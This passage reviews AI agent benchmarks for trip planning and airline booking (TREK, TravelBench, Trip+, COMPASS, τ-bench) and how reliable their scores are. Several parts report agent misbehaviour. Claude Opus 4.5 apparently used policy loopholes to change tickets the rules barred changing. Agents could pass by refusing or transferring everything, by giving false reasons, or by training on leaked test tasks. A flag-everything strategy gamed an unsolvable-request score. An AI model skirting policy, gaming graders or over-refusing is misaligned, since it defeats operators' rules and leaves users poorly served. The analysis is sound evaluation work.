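Qi and colleagues argue that, because the reference plans score full marks, "every remaining gap is an agent limitation rather than scorer strictness". The reference plans prove that each solvable task has a solution, but not that an agent could work out from the request what the solution had to include.

Requests usually describe the travellers using one or more of 13 types, such as "with pets" or "business travelers". The program has a list of suitable facilities for each type, and the table shows some of them.

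| Type of traveller | Hotel facilities | Attraction facilities |
|---|---|---|
| With pets | Pet-friendly rooms, pet rest areas, pet beds, durable flooring | Pet-friendly areas, water stations, pet rest zones |
| Disabled traveller | Accessible entrances, ramps or lifts, adapted rooms or bathrooms, Braille signage | Ramps, lifts, wheelchair rental, accessible toilets |
| Business travellers | Fast Wi-Fi, business centre, meeting rooms, laundry, printing | Fast Wi-Fi |
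| Photography | Scenic rooms, sunrise calls, photography packages | Photo spots, guided photo tours, charging stations |

For most traveller types, the hotel and at least one attraction in each city must each have at least one facility listed for that type. There are lists for rental cars too. Luxury travellers also need a five-star hotel, and food lovers need a hotel with a well-rated restaurant.

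Some of these needs are easy to guess, such as a hotel that accepts pets for a traveller bringing a dog. It is less obvious that a business traveller needs to visit an attraction with fast Wi-Fi, or that a photographer's rental car should come with "remote shooting support".

The rule can also be too lenient, because one facility is enough. A hotel with Braille signage but no accessible entrance would pass for a traveller who uses a wheelchair, so an agent could get full marks for a trip that this person could not take.

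Full marks also require success in every city and for every type of traveller. A trip to three cities for an elderly traveller with a pet involves 12 separate checks on hotels and attractions alone. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. GPT-5.6's score of 46.3% therefore doesn't mean it missed more than half of the individual needs.

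Qi and colleagues cite surveys and other sources to show that the types of traveller exist and have broad concerns such as accessibility or parking. They acknowledge that no survey supports the specific facilities on their lists, which they call their own "operationalisation" and chose so that a program can check them. They also discarded an earlier set of rules that treated 19 pairs of types, such as elderly travellers and solo women, as incompatible. An audit of the database found thousands of places that suited both types in each pair, so those rules would have penalised correct plans.

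Software benchmarks have the same problem with unstated requirements. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestJack* that a reference solution can include behaviour its author considered necessary but a reader of the task could not have known about. If more than half of the models that otherwise solved the task skip an unstated requirement, they propose treating it as ambiguous and not penalising any model for missing it.

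Each of the 15 models in TREK missed at least one unstated need on more than half of the applicable tasks. This is at least a warning sign that the lists may be unfair, but it is not proof, because the proposed test applies to one requirement at a time and Yao and colleagues note that models sometimes skip clear requirements. Failure rates for each facility would be more informative, because they would show whether agents mostly missed pet-friendly rooms or Wi-Fi at attractions.

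There is also evidence that the score reflects skill. Agents are told that the type of traveller is a requirement and affects the score. Search results list every facility, and agents can search for a particular one. GPT-5.6 met all the unstated needs on 46.3% of tasks, compared with 8.8% for the weakest models, and that difference is hard to explain by luck alone.

Other benchmarks make hidden requirements fairer. *Behavior2Trip* supplies the traveller's past behaviour as a clue. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested phone assistants on 205 requests with unstated requirements. Two independent experts had to agree that an agent could discover each requirement without tricks and that most people would share the expectation. The researchers also kept only requests that at least one leading model had handled perfectly, which shows that the requirements could be worked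 out. TREK's reviewers checked the reference plans and whether they suited the types of traveller, but Qi and colleagues do not report testing whether people could guess the lists.

Running the same tasks with the facilities stated would directly separate guessing from planning. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) made this kind of comparison for book recommendations, testing four agents on three versions of each request. On requests that had an answer, the agents succeeded 97.5% of the time when the simulated reader stated every requirement at the start, 75.6% when the agents had to ask for some requirements, and 28.3% when the reader never revealed some of them.

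If GPT-5.6 scored almost perfectly on a version of TREK with the facilities stated, its main problem would be guessing what the lists contain. If it still failed about half the time, the problem would be how it searches and books.

TREK also forbids agents from asking the traveller questions. A human travel agent could ask a disabled customer what kind of room they need. When Narasimhan and Narasimhan told their agents to ask about unstated requirements, every agent succeeded at least 93.1% of the time on the version where asking helped. An agent that fails TREK by guessing wrongly might therefore serve a real customer well if it asked first.

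### One program and 15 calls

Qi and colleagues ran every model in the same program, with a limit of 15 calls to the search and submission tools. They estimate that an agent needs one search for each flight and, in each city, one search each for hotels, attractions and cars. On that basis, a round trip through three cities with rental cars takes 14 calls, including the submission. That leaves one call to confirm that a named hotel exists or to search again for a room with ramps. Agents can search several cities at once, which may save calls, but the limit is still likely to matter most on complicated trips. Nova-Pro scored 0.0% partly because in some runs it used up its calls without submitting a plan.

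Better software might raise the scores considerably, as it did on TravelPlanner. TREK's precise rules on budgets and travel times seem well suited to a solver, but none of the 15 agents used one. Qi and colleagues define the agent as the model plus its program, so an agent can have a gap that comes from its program rather than its model.

The provider blocked Anthropic's Claude models where the researchers ran the tests, and GPT-5.6 was the only leading proprietary model they included. They therefore describe its 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best models could achieve. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which Narasimhan and Narasimhan tested on books.

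Each model attempted each task once, so the 95% interval around GPT-5.6's score (41.9% to 50.4%) reflects the number of tasks and not how much the agent's behaviour varies between attempts.

Qi and colleagues also had people rate the reference plans but not the agents' plans. They say the most valuable next step would be to compare TREK's rankings with independent human ratings on realistic trips. They have not yet measured how well the results carry over to live booking sites.

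## TravelBench, Trip+ and COMPASS: recorded data and conversations

TravelBench, Trip+ and COMPASS use records of real places and services, whereas TREK invented its own. Their simulated travellers can also add or change requests during the conversation. But in TravelBench's conversations, 53% to 77% of the agents' tool calls had no recorded answer, so a language model made one up. Grading is also harder, because much of what makes a trip good is a matter of taste. Even an automatic score calibrated against travel experts matches the experts' preferred plan only 60% of the time.

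### Requests to a map service

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents TravelBench, a benchmark built from requests that people made to Amap, the map service of the Chinese company Alibaba, between August and November 2025. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

People ask Amap for more than whole trip plans. One driver heading to a railway station writes "my car no power, I go charge a bit ah", and needs a charging point and two routes. Another user wants the nearest branch of a barbecue chain. The agent receives these messages as written, including the hesitations and missing words.

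Agents have ten tools, none of which can book anything. Five search the map or plan routes, and the others look up flights, trains, current weather, forecasts and web pages.

The benchmark has 500 single-turn requests, 500 multi-turn requests and 100 unsolvable ones. To separate the first two groups, the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash attempt each solvable request three times. A request counted as single-turn if at least four of the six attempts finished without a question to the user, and as multi-turn if none did. They left out requests in between. Human reviewers agreed with 97 of 100 sampled single-turn labels and 95 of 100 multi-turn labels.

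In the multi-turn subtask, GPT-4.1 plays the traveller using a profile that the agent cannot see. The preferences in the profile are generalised from a real user's, but a language model made up details such as family structure and lifestyle. The simulated traveller mentions a preference only if the agent asks about it.

### A recording with gaps

Cheng and colleagues recorded the service by running several language models on the requests many times with the real tools. They saved every tool call with its reply, about 200,000 in total. An agent that makes exactly the same call during a test receives the saved reply.

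If the agent's tool call is not in the cache, a program finds the eight most similar saved calls and gives them to GPT-4.1 with their replies. GPT-4.1 then writes a new reply in the same format. The agent is not told that this reply is simulated.

The researchers say that the cache covers most calls and that misses come from small differences in wording, such as "Beijing City" instead of "Beijing". Their own figures show much lower coverage:

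| Model | Calls found in cache, multi-turn | Calls found in cache, single-turn | Overall score, recorded tools | Overall score, live tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 41% | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29% | 59% | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 47% | 61% | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 23% | 56% | 55.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-5.1 made 4,503 calls in the multi-turn subtask. The cache had replies to only about 1,050 of them, even though GPT-5.1 was one of the models used to fill it.

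Many of these misses are probably harmless. If an agent searches for ten restaurants near a station and the cache has a search for five, GPT-4.1 can copy most of its reply from the saved one. But it is also instructed to generate "several reasonable entries" for a list and to keep numbers within a reasonable range. Some of the hotels and trains that agents recommend may therefore not exist.

The last two columns of the table show that switching from recorded to live tools changed the scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points, no more than they usually vary between repeated runs. This suggests that the simulated replies hardly affect a model's average score. Few benchmarks include such a comparison.

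It does not show that the replies were accurate, because the grader checks an agent's answer against whatever the tools returned. An agent gets the same mark for correctly passing on an invented timetable as for a real one. A third of the overall score comes from the unsolvable requests, for which agents hardly need the tools.

### What a score of 75 means

Gemini 3 Flash acts as the LLM judge. It rates each attempt from 1 to 5 on planning and tool use, on extracting the right information, and on presentation. In the multi-turn subtask, it also rates how well the agent questioned the traveller. A second check, also on a scale of 1 to 5, lowers ratings that look too generous, which happens in about 3% of cases. The formula is

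score = (average rating − 1) / 4 × (second check / 5) × (1 − share of malformed tool calls).

In one conversation, a traveller wanted to drive the 1,641 km from Foshan to Dali. The agent assumed the trip would start that day without asking. The judge gave the agent 3 for planning and 3 for its questions. If the other two ratings were 5, the average would be 4 and the score would be 0.75 before any deductions.

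Cheng and colleagues present this conversation as a failure, but its score of 75 out of 100 is about what the best models averaged overall. An average of 75 therefore doesn't mean that three out of four travellers got what they needed. The benchmark has no equivalent of TravelPlanner's final pass rate.

The models in the table below date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

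| Model | Multi-turn | Single-turn | Unsolvable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 57.5 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4.4 | 5.8 | 90.3 | 33.5 |

The overall score is the plain average of the three subtask scores, so the 100 unsolvable requests count as much as 500 of the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 was best at helping travellers with solvable requests, but its result on the unsolvable ones put it behind Qwen-Plus and GPT-5.1 overall.

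A request is unsolvable if the ten tools cannot handle it, if it lacks essential information, or if it has no clear intent. For example, a driver stuck at a closed road asks to be told when the traffic clears, but the agent has no tool for checking traffic or sending alerts. The agent passes if its first response contains a tag that marks the request as unsolved.

This subtask rewards caution but doesn't penalise excessive caution. The tag appears in the instructions only for the unsolvable requests, so an agent that always used it would score 100% on those without lowering its other scores. The small Llama model came close to that, scoring 90.3% on the unsolvable requests and almost nothing on the rest. In TREK, by contrast, an agent that refuses unnecessarily fails the task.

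The researchers kept only those requests that GPT-5.1, Qwen-Plus and Qwen3-235B had all classified as unsolvable. When the same models acted as agents, they failed to flag 20%, 16% and 48% of these requests, respectively. The classification instructions were more detailed and included worked examples, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a model that can recognise an impossible request when asked to classify it may still attempt it when acting as an agent.

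### Trip+: changing a plan that already exists

In TravelBench, most conversations end once the agent has answered the request. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the traveller keeps changing the plan. It has 153 conversations, with 570 user turns in total, set in 40 Chinese cities. A program wrote the conversations, and the agent can see the traveller's profile from the start.

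At each turn, the agent must produce a full itinerary, ask a question or declare that there is no solution. Producing an itinerary is usually right. If the traveller says "change the restaurant" without saying which meal, the agent should ask. It should declare that there is no solution only if the traveller has ruled out further questions and the tool results prove that the conditions conflict, for example because every available route costs more than a fixed budget. If the agent chooses the wrong type of response, the itinerary is not graded.

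Some conversations include disruptions. The program chooses an event that suits the city and date, such as rain, crowds, heavy traffic, a closure or a lost booking option, and writes a message in which the traveller reports it. A script then checks whether the new plan accounts for the event, for instance by moving an outdoor visit to avoid the rain, and still meets the earlier conditions.

The Trip+ database stays the same throughout, so a hotel search would presumably still return a hotel that the traveller has reported as full. Trip+ therefore tests whether an agent can act on problems the traveller reports, but not whether it would discover them itself. On a real trip, the first sign of a problem may be a failed booking or an unread airline notice.

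Agents often struggled even when the traveller told them what had happened. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best plans overall. In the conversations with disruptions, it chose the right type of response 90% of the time, but it met only 60% of the new requirements and kept 77% of the earlier ones. In the longest conversations, of five turns, the share of new requirements it met fell to 41% when the message at the third turn was ambiguous.

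These figures are averages over individual checks. Chen and colleagues do not report how many conversations were correct from start to finish. That share could be much lower, as it was for whole plans in TravelPlanner.

Trip+ uses fixed reference costs instead of live fares. Its budget check therefore tests whether an agent can add up listed prices and stay within a limit, not whether the traveller could buy the trip for that amount.

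One of the published plans fits the budget but would be unpleasant to follow. A couple from Beijing want four days in Shenzhen for 5,400 to 7,200 yuan, and the plan costs 6,555. On the second day, they take a 74-minute taxi ride to a seaside boardwalk, then another 74-minute ride back to a duck porridge shop near their hotel for lunch. They eat four of their six meals at this shop. On the last day, they reach the airport at 11:11 for a 17:00 flight. TravelPlanner would reject this plan for repeating a restaurant, but the taxi rides and the airport wait seem worse.

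Trip+ has pace rules meant to catch such problems. For a traveller who wants a relaxed trip, a plan gets full marks for pace only if it has at most three attractions a day, no day longer than ten hours and no start before 8 am, among other conditions. Chen and colleagues found pacing problems in 99% of the valid plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

That could mean the plans are exhausting, the rules are too strict, or both. The researchers based the rules' topics on tourism studies but chose the numerical limits themselves, and they say the limits should be adjusted using surveys of real travellers. Until then, the 99% is weak evidence about how tired a traveller would be.

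### COMPASS: an acceptable trip or the best one

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents respect a traveller's limits but fail to meet the traveller's goal. For example, if a traveller asks for the cheapest trip under $2,200, a $2,100 trip is within the limit but is a poor answer if another suitable trip costs $1,200.

The benchmark covers trips to 20 US national parks. Its database has more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers from real booking data, plus 50 invented hiking and tour permits modelled on real ones. Of the 281 tasks, 142 need only a hotel, 69 need a hotel and flights, and 70 need a hotel, flights and a permit. GPT-5 plays the traveller and reveals the requirements gradually.

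Each task has hard limits, such as dates and a budget, and a goal that a program can measure. The goal may be the lowest price, the highest-rated hotel or as many items as possible from a wish list, such as a spa, a pool and a direct flight. A program goes through every combination of offers, removes those that break a limit and ranks the rest.

The acceptable rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's recommendation respects all the limits. The optimal rate is the share in which it is also among the top 10% of acceptable combinations. For example, if 300 combinations respect the limits, any of the 30 cheapest counts as optimal. For every model tested, the optimal rate was about 20 percentage points below the acceptable rate. The gap would be larger if only the best combination counted.

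Agents seem to stop searching too soon. For example, to find the cheapest weekend of a month, an agent has to check every weekend. More than 80% of GPT-5's acceptable recommendations were in the top 5% when one search was enough, but about 60% were when more than five searches were needed.

One traveller wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August. GPT-5 searched dates throughout the month and avoided weekends, which are more expensive on average in this data. But it searched only for hotels with free cancellation, which the traveller had not requested, and this may have excluded cheaper rooms. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two sets of dates and booked a hotel that did not match the flights.

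Better tools might reduce the gap without a better model. TravelBench's flight search can compare several days at once, while each search in the Yellowstone example covered one departure date and one return date. Newer models may also search more thoroughly than those of 2025. But a traveller looking at the result can tell from the total whether the trip is over budget, not whether it costs $300 more than necessary.

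### What survives in a recording

Recordings preserve some of the difficulties of using real services. In the Foshan conversation, the train search rejected "Dali, Yunnan" as an unrecognised region, and the agent had to try something else. Another agent searched for a building in Shenyang near the coordinates it had, found nothing, and succeeded only after searching the whole city. TREK's error messages mostly concern badly formed calls, so its agents less often have to recover when a reasonable query fails.

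Real data also keeps the patterns that experienced travellers rely on. Avoiding weekends makes sense in COMPASS because real midweek trips were cheaper, but it would be useless with TravelPlanner's random fares.

Recorded data, like the other sandboxes, leaves out the passage of time. COMPASS can identify the best option only because every offer stays available while the program compares them. An agent can also run ten more searches and return to the first fare it found. On a live site that fare may rise in the meantime, so the thoroughness the benchmark rewards could cost a traveller money.

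None of the three benchmarks includes a purchase, so they can't show what an agent does when a card is declined. TravelBench ends with advice, Trip+ with an itinerary and COMPASS with a list of chosen offers.

TravelBench's cache is also limited to the tool calls that earlier models made. The more a newer agent's searches differ from theirs, the fewer of its calls will probably be in the cache, and the more its test will rely on GPT-4.1's imitation of Amap.

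### Whether travel experts agree with the graders

When Cheng and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same attempts, the overall scores barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 points. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is accurate. They then had three people rate 100 of GPT-5.1's conversations by the same criteria. On the five-point scale, the judge differed from their ratings by 0.52 on average, while each person differed from the group's median by 0.48.

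The judge therefore applies the criteria much as people do, at least for one strong model. Their agreement doesn't show that the criteria capture what travellers want, because the people were following the same criteria.

Trip+ tries to measure the traveller's experience directly. Four language models each play the traveller, go through the plan activity by activity, and rate aspects such as physical comfort and time pressure. All 18 agents had median scores between 47.6 and 51.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means a rating of 3 out of 5, or "acceptable", so all the agents were rated about acceptable and the scores hardly distinguish them.

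Human reviewers found that 93% of the ratings they checked were consistent with the plan, the profile and the scoring guide. In one of the exceptions, a simulated traveller gave an activity 2 out of 5 for schedule comfort because it considered a 09:02 start "early". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a language model cannot feel tired and that tests with real travellers are still needed.

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study from the travel company Trip.com, compared an automatic score with the opinions of travel experts because, for most of the company's users, a plan can meet every stated condition and still be a bad one. Of more than 300,000 requests to its trip planner in one month, 39.3% gave only a destination and a length of stay, 38.3% were written in the user's own words, and only 22.4% used the checklist of detailed preferences, which is closest to the kind of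 request that TravelPlanner tests.

TripScore first checks that a plan is correctly formatted and feasible. It then combines measures of quality, such as how full each day is and how close together the stops are, with measures of how well the plan suits the user. Like TravelPlanner's sole-planning mode, it supplies the travel data, which is from August 2025, and does not test how well an agent searches for it.

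TripScore's measures are weighted using 203 travel experts' comparisons of 1,468 pairs of feasible plans, with three experts judging each pair. On pairs with a clear majority, TripScore scored the experts' preferred plan higher 60.29% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time, although that figure is not strictly comparable because it includes pairs without a clear majority.

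Qu and colleagues estimate that TripScore achieves about 82% of the possible agreement with experts, after adjusting for disagreement among the experts themselves. This figure makes TripScore sound better than it is, because a coin toss would also achieve a large part of that agreement. LLM judges did no better than TripScore. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them at comparing two plans directly, agreed with the experts 60.09% of the time.

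An automatic score like this is a poor guide to which of two plans a particular traveller should choose. It can still help compare agents, because errors on individual plans partly cancel out over many trips. Qu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with four versions of a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on requests with few constraints. The table shows how often each grader preferred GPT-5.4's plan.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | TripScore preferred GPT-5.4 | Experts preferred GPT-5.4 |
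|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.6% | 70.1% |
| Trained on example plans | 58.7% | 54.9% |
| Trained on its own best plans | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.9% | 47.7% |

TripScore and the experts ranked the four versions in the same order, with similar margins. The evidence covers only one family of models, and the expert figures include only pairs that all three experts agreed on, which are probably easier to judge.

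Trip.com then tested the last version on its users. The reinforcement learning had used only the rule-based parts of TripScore as its reward. Users accepted 16.1% of the new model's 113,783 plans, compared with 7.35% of 425,784 plans from the commercial model the company had used before. This is some evidence of predictive validity, since training a model to score well on the rules produced plans that users accepted more often. But the test compared only two models, and Qu and colleagues do not name the old one or report its TripScore. They also counted a plan as a success when the user accepted it, before anyone had tried to book the hotel or catch the flight.

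## τ-bench airline: changing bookings under company rules

When τ-bench appeared in 2024, the best agent completed 35% of the requests in its airline test. The top score is now about 80%, although the developers have since revised the tasks and rules. Agents in this test change and cancel reservations, which the itinerary benchmarks don't test, and they often have to refuse what a customer wants. The grade depends mostly on what the reservation database contains at the end, so an agent can pass while serving the customer badly. τ-bench also introduced pass^k, a measure of how consistently an agent succeeds at the same request.

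### A policy, a database and a customer with a script

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. Its fictional airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities. The airline test has 50 tasks.

The agent starts with a policy document a few pages long, which gives the current time as 3 pm on 15 May 2024 and lists the airline's rules. For example, a customer can add checked bags to a reservation but not remove them, and can pay with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. Before making any change, the agent must describe it and get an explicit yes from the customer.

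The agent has 13 tools. Five only read data, and six can change the database by booking or cancelling a reservation, changing its flights, passengers or bags, or issuing a compensation certificate. The other two are a calculator and a transfer to a human agent. According to the policy, the software doesn't check the rules on changing flights or cancelling, so the agent has to.

The user simulator plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, Sophia Silva wants the same flight from Chicago to Philadelphia that she took on 10 May, but she doesn't know its number. She wants to bring Kevin Smith if the total is at most $500 and will otherwise travel alone. She has no bags, refuses insurance and will pay only with one of her travel certificates.

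The instructions are this detailed because the grader accepts only one outcome. If Sophia had no preference about payment, the simulator might choose a credit card in one run and a certificate in the next, and the two runs would end with different databases. The developers tested draft instructions with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. Many real travellers are less decided than Sophia, and the test mostly leaves out helping them choose, which is part of a human agent's job.

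### When the first answer has to be no

*τ-bench* illustrates the test with a customer called Mia Li, who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change her flight, she wants it to cancel the reservation and book a new one.

The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked at 6 pm the previous day. The policy forbids changing flights on a basic economy ticket, so the agent has to refuse. A more expensive ticket would not have helped, because the policy never allows a new destination. However, customers can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, and only 21 hours have passed. The agent explains this and offers to cancel and rebook. In the published conversation, the customer then asks the agent only to cancel, and it does.

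To get this right, the agent has to combine the ticket type, the booking time and two rules, none of which Mia mentioned. If she had asked four hours later, cancelling would have broken the policy unless the airline had cancelled the flight or she had insurance that covered her reason.

The airline test depends heavily on such rules. Without the policy document, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On τ-bench's retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. GPT-3.5 scored about the same on the airline tasks with the document (10.8%) as without it (9.6%), so it probably made little use of the rules.

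### Comparing two databases

Each task has an answer key, which lists the tool calls that change the database correctly and any information that the customer must receive. When the conversation ends, the grader makes the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's version. It also searches the agent's messages for the required information. The score is

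reward = database matches × required information given,

where each term is either 0 or 1. Searches and other read-only calls don't affect the comparison, and the conversation can take any course.

Agents get no partial credit on a task. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to language models from many providers, runs the newer version of the test and explains several results on its *τ²-Bench: Airline* leaderboard. In one task, a customer wants to downgrade five business-class reservations to economy and know the total saving. GPT-4o mini made all five changes correctly but reported a saving of $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it scored zero. An agent that answered "$23,552.50" would fail too, because the grader searches for the exact text "23553".

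In another task, a customer asks to cancel a basic economy ticket that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance. GPT-4o mini cancelled it and promised a $208 refund in one run, but cited the 24-hour rule and refused in another.

### pass^k: succeeding every time

An airline needs an agent that refuses such a cancellation every time, because many customers will ask for one. pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and succeeds in c of them, the estimate for that task is

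pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With four attempts and three successes, for example, there are six possible pairs, and three of them contain two successes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 50%. Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

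Programming benchmarks often use pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

In the same example, pass@2 is 100%, because every pair includes a success. This measure makes sense when a program can test several solutions and keep one that works, but an airline can't cancel a customer's flight in several ways and keep the best result.

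Two agents with the same average can have very different results on these measures:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.6 | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |

These are the two extremes. For any agent with an average success rate of p, pass^k is between p^k and p.

### Scores in 2024

GPT-4o had the highest airline score in the original paper, 35.2%, just ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 34.7%. Sierra later updated *τ-bench*'s code repository with scores for up to four attempts. The last column shows what pass^4 would have been if the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task.

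| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^4 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 3.1% |

Both agents' scores fell by about half when they had to succeed four times in a row. These scores were still much higher than those in the last column, so the agents must have handled some requests reliably and others only occasionally.

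pass^k measures only what Rabanser and colleagues call consistency. The customer's instructions and the database are the same in every attempt, and only the wording of the conversation varies. An agent with a perfect pass^8 could still fail if a tool timed out or a customer wanted something slightly different.

### τ²-bench and τ³-bench

Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced *τ²-bench* in June 2025. It mainly adds telephone-support tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. Customers in the airline tasks can still only talk to the agent.

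The researchers also revised the airline tasks. They ran each one, looked for vague instructions or more than one valid outcome, and rewrote the instructions where necessary. They changed the policy too. For example, Gold members in business class now get four free bags instead of three, and customers can no longer change cabin after flying part of the trip. These changes can alter the correct answer to a task, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

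The simulated customers still made mistakes after the revision. Two reviewers checked each of 100 airline conversations and found simulator mistakes in 47. In 13, the mistake made the task impossible, for instance because the customer asked for something that contradicted the instructions. Even a perfect agent would therefore have scored only about 87% with that simulator. GPT-4.1 scored 56% on the airline tasks, so the simulator may have caused almost a third of its failures. The original paper attributed at most 4% of the failed airline conversations it sampled to the simulator.

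τ³-bench was released on 18 March 2026, according to Barres. It corrects more of the older tasks; according to Princeton's description, 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test have known faults. It also adds two tests that are closer to how a large company works. Neither is specifically about airlines, but both suggest that the standard airline test is easier than the real job.

In the first, a bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and the agent has to find the ones that apply. Sierra reports that the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of these tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. A real airline's fare rules, partner agreements and disruption procedures are probably more like this collection than like a policy of a few pages.

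The second tests agents that speak with customers by phone. The simulated callers interrupt, have accents and call from noisy places on poor connections. Text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of the tasks, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions. The voice agents often misheard a name or email address and then could not identify the customer. Barres wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text agents that don't reason, which scored about 54% in Sierra's tests.

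### The newest airline scores

AI companies often quote τ-bench results when they release a model, as Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard* announcement points out. The table shows how both the airline scores and the test itself have changed.

| Tested by | Model | Tasks | Simulated customer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (2024) | GPT-4o | Original | GPT-4 | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench (2025) | GPT-4.1 | Revised | GPT-4.1 | 56% |
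| Anthropic (2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 | τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 70.1% |
| Anthropic (2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's corrected version | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.8% |
| OpenRouter (November 2026) | GPT-5.1 | τ²-bench, probably corrected | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% |

Agents have clearly improved since 2024, but the table can't show by how much. Correcting the tasks alone added almost 18 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score. Anthropic also gave the model extra instructions aimed at its known weaknesses. OpenRouter says that changing the simulator also shifts every model's score. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which describes a training method for language models, used yet another simulator, Claude Opus 4.6.

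The airline test no longer separates the leading models well. On OpenRouter's leaderboard, 39 of the 141 entries are within five points of the top score. GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, ranks first at $0.39 per task, while the small model GLM 5.3 Flash scores 75.8% for less than a cent per task. The test has only 50 tasks, so if they are treated as a sample of all possible requests, the margin of error on a score of 80% could be as large as ±11 points. OpenRouter uses the results to compare companies that host the same model, not to find the most capable model.

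OpenRouter publishes average scores but not pass^k. GPT-5.1's average of 80% is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 17% to 80%, so the newest leaderboard doesn't show how consistently the model succeeds across repeated attempts at the same task.

The tasks are also public, so developers can train or prompt an agent with them. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, removed all results from one type of agent because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. OpenRouter argues that leaks matter less here than in a quiz because an agent still has to carry out every step correctly.

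Anthropic advises against using the airline test to compare models or judge how well they follow policies, because Claude Opus 4.5 found loopholes in the test's policy. When customers with basic economy tickets asked to change flights, the model sometimes upgraded them to economy and then changed the flight, although the answer key expected a refusal. In other cases, it cancelled the ticket and made a new booking, which is the solution the original paper recommends for Mia Li. Anthropic found that the model stopped using such workarounds when the policy explicitly ruled out every way of changing the flight. An airline would therefore need to write its rules more carefully than τ-bench's developers did.

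### What the grade rewards and what it ignores

The airline test covers abilities that a test of itineraries can't, such as following company rules and making irreversible changes. None of the tools can restore a cancelled reservation, for example. An agent also has to refuse requests that the airline forbids. TREK tests refusal too, but only of impossible trips. In τ-bench, the software would carry out a forbidden cancellation, so the agent has to enforce the rule itself.

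An agent can easily pass refusal tasks for the wrong reason, though. If the correct response is to change nothing, the answer key is often empty, and the grader only checks that the database is unchanged. An agent that transferred every customer to a human would pass these tasks, and so would one that refused correctly but gave the customer a false reason. The key may include a note such as "agent should refuse the cancellation", but OpenRouter's version doesn't check whether the agent did so.

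The same gap affects successful changes. An agent can skip the required confirmation, be rude, or ask for the same detail three times and still earn full marks. Speed doesn't affect the score either, though the ten highest-scoring entries on OpenRouter's leaderboard averaged anywhere from 71 seconds to 13.4 minutes per task.

The order of an agent's actions also doesn't matter if the final database is correct. To rebook someone like Mia Li, a careful agent would find a seat to San Francisco before cancelling her ticket to Los Angeles. An agent that cancelled first and then searched would get the same grade, because nobody else buys seats in the sandbox. On a live booking system, the last seat could sell in between and leave her with no flight.

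## Errors found in the τ-bench airline tasks

An agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, slightly more than the best model in the original paper, so the original scores were too high for weak agents. Later audits found faults in about half of the 50 tasks. Most of these faults made good agents fail, which made strong agents' scores too low.

### Passing by doing nothing

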